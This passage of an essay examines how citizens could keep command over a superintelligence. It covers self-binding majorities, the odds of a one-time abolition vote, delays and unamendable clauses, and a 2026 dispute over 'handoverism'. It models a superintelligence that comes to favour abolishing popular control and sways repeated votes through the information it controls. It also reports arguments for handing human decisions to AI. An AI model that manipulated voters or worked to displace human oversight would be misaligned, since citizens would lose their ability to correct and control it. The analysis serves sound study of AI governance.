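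The argument is stronger for an electorate, because the majority would also be selling everyone who voted no, and their children, into slavery. But people often accept limited losses of liberty, for instance when they join an army for a fixed term. If citizens put someone else in charge of the superintelligence for five years, with a guaranteed way to take command back, that would be more like enlisting than like selling themselves into slavery.

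Karl Popper discussed a related paradox in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If the majority ought to rule and it chooses a tyrant, a believer in majority rule seems bound both to accept the tyrant and to oppose him. Popper's solution was to stop asking who should rule. He valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and on that view a democrat can resist a vote for tyranny without contradiction. A superintelligence designed to obey every majority would install the tyrant, but one whose first rule was to keep rulers removable would refuse.

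In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that a constitution's amendment clause cannot logically authorize its own replacement. The old clause allows changes only by its own procedure, so a new clause that allows them only by a different procedure contradicts the source of its supposed authority. Ross held that a valid argument cannot contradict its own premise. He concluded that lawyers must rely on an unwritten higher rule to obey the present authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

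Peter Suber replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems change their amendment clauses and continue to function. In his view, such changes are valid because people accept them, whatever strict logic implies.

In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out two possible rules when he discussed whether the British Parliament could bind its successors. Under one, each majority can decide anything except to bind later majorities. Under the other, it can bind them permanently. If citizens ordered a superintelligence to obey only Mr Smith from then on, the next year's voters could cancel the order under the first rule but not under the second. Because the system might have to act before anyone knew what people would accept, its designers would have to choose between these rules before the vote, and might do so without realising it.

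The drawback of the first rule is that no living majority can change it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to argue that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that letting constitutions expire regularly would make government and property insecure.

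Jefferson's objection would be more serious with a superintelligence, because an obedient machine might apply old rules to the letter for a thousand years, while judges and officials often relax rules that no longer make sense. But the objection counts even more heavily against abolishing popular command than against a rule that keeps the vote open, because abolition denies later generations every choice rather than just one.

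### A vote that only has to pass once

Popular command has to survive every attempt to abolish it, while its opponents need to win only once. If there is a 1% chance each year that abolition passes, the chance that it passes at some point in a century is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If abolition needed two majorities, each with an independent 1% chance each year, both would pass in one year in 10,000 on average. The risk over a century would be about 1%.

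Two real votes would rarely be independent. Suppose one year in fifty brings a panic, such as a war, during which abolition passes 45% of the time. In other years it passes one time in a thousand. The average is still about 1% a year. But if both votes take place in the same panic, both pass about 20% of the time, and the risk of abolition over a century is about 33%. Holding the second vote after the panic has ended would bring the risk back to 1% or less.

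A delay between votes protects much less if the superintelligence itself influences both. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that it starts to favour abolition, or 39% over a century, and that it can then win any vote nine times in ten. It would win two votes in a row 81% of the time and five in a row 59% of the time. Even if it tried only once, the risk of abolition over a century would be about 32% with two votes and 23% with five, however many years separated them. Making the votes more independent would require citizens to have sources of information that the system did not control.

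### Delays, thresholds and unamendable clauses

A supermajority rule would probably not have saved democracy in Athens or France. Nobody opposed the plan at Colonus, and the lowest official yes vote in the French plebiscites was 82%. High thresholds protect against a narrow majority in a free debate, but fear and censorship tend to produce lopsided results.

Delay has worked better, though not always. A second vote saved Mytilene, and the Athenians had turned against the Four Hundred within four months. But when the French voted again eleven months after the 1851 plebiscite, they gave Louis-Napoleon an even larger majority, after he had governed the country and controlled its press in the meantime. A delay is therefore much more useful if the old system stays in charge until the second vote.

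Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments to certain principles, including human dignity and the principle that all state authority comes from the people. The drafters remembered that in 1933 parliament had passed the Enabling Act with more than the required two-thirds majority, letting Hitler's cabinet make laws. Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself, so a majority might try to repeal it first and then amend the rest, much as the plotters at Colonus began by disabling the *graphe paranomon*. German lawyers generally think that it protects itself by implication. A similar rule for a superintelligence should explicitly protect itself from repeal.

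Under a sunset rule, a power expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The Enabling Act was due to expire in April 1937, but by then the Nazis controlled the parliament that renewed it. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could make self-government safer by making sunset rules more reliable. If citizens told it to stop obeying a temporary ruler on a certain date, and the ruler could not change that instruction, it would stop.

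It may be best to combine one unamendable rule, that citizens can always take back authority they have given away, with an expiry date on each transfer and a long delay before it takes effect. Citizens who were tired of popular command could then switch to an elected parliament, since later voters could switch back. The rule should protect the power to vote but allow the list of voters to change. Under a fixed list, the Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 could have excluded women permanently. Citizens would also need to keep polling places, paper voter rolls and a way to stop the superintelligence without its help.

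### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who work on AI think humanity should eventually give up command. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people at high-stakes decisions. The essay compares the handoff to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. It sets six conditions, including strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions on less important matters, such as running a company.

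Another condition is "no lock-in", which here means the AIs must be willing to revise their own values. None of the six conditions requires that people be able to take power back, as voters can from their representatives. A revocable transfer would let people benefit from better decisions and still correct a mistake. It might not satisfy Bentham's Bulldog, who expects people would probably refuse to act on some moral truths even if AIs discovered them. The disagreement with popular command is therefore partly about whether people should be free to reject good advice.

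Critics call this position handoverism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds it hard to see what part most people's consent would play. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would tell a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. In October, OpenAI's Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that many in the industry accept that AI will take over because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

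The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Unnamed sources told her that many people at Anthropic think humans should hand some of their decisions to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

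Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it could often be good to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Castro writes that Axios stood by its report.

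Observers disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

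Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear enough for a car but much less clear for a standing instruction such as keeping every coastal town safe from floods, which sounds like a task but could involve moving towns and taking people's land. A country could give up most of its authority one task at a time without voting to do so. People could also lose control without a vote if AI systems that build their own successors outpace people's ability to steer them, as Meta's Alexandr Wang warned, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026).

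On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen if a lab did not.

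Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a serious difficulty for popular command, because citizens can give orders to an obedient system without understanding what they have ordered. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A referendum could address that question, though they did not propose one.

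Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover, and that every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would agree, through a citizens' assembly or a national referendum, to let AI improve itself. Arrow and Fisher's argument would favour holding that vote early. A public that voted no could reconsider a year later if other countries also held back, but one that voted yes might not get another chance.
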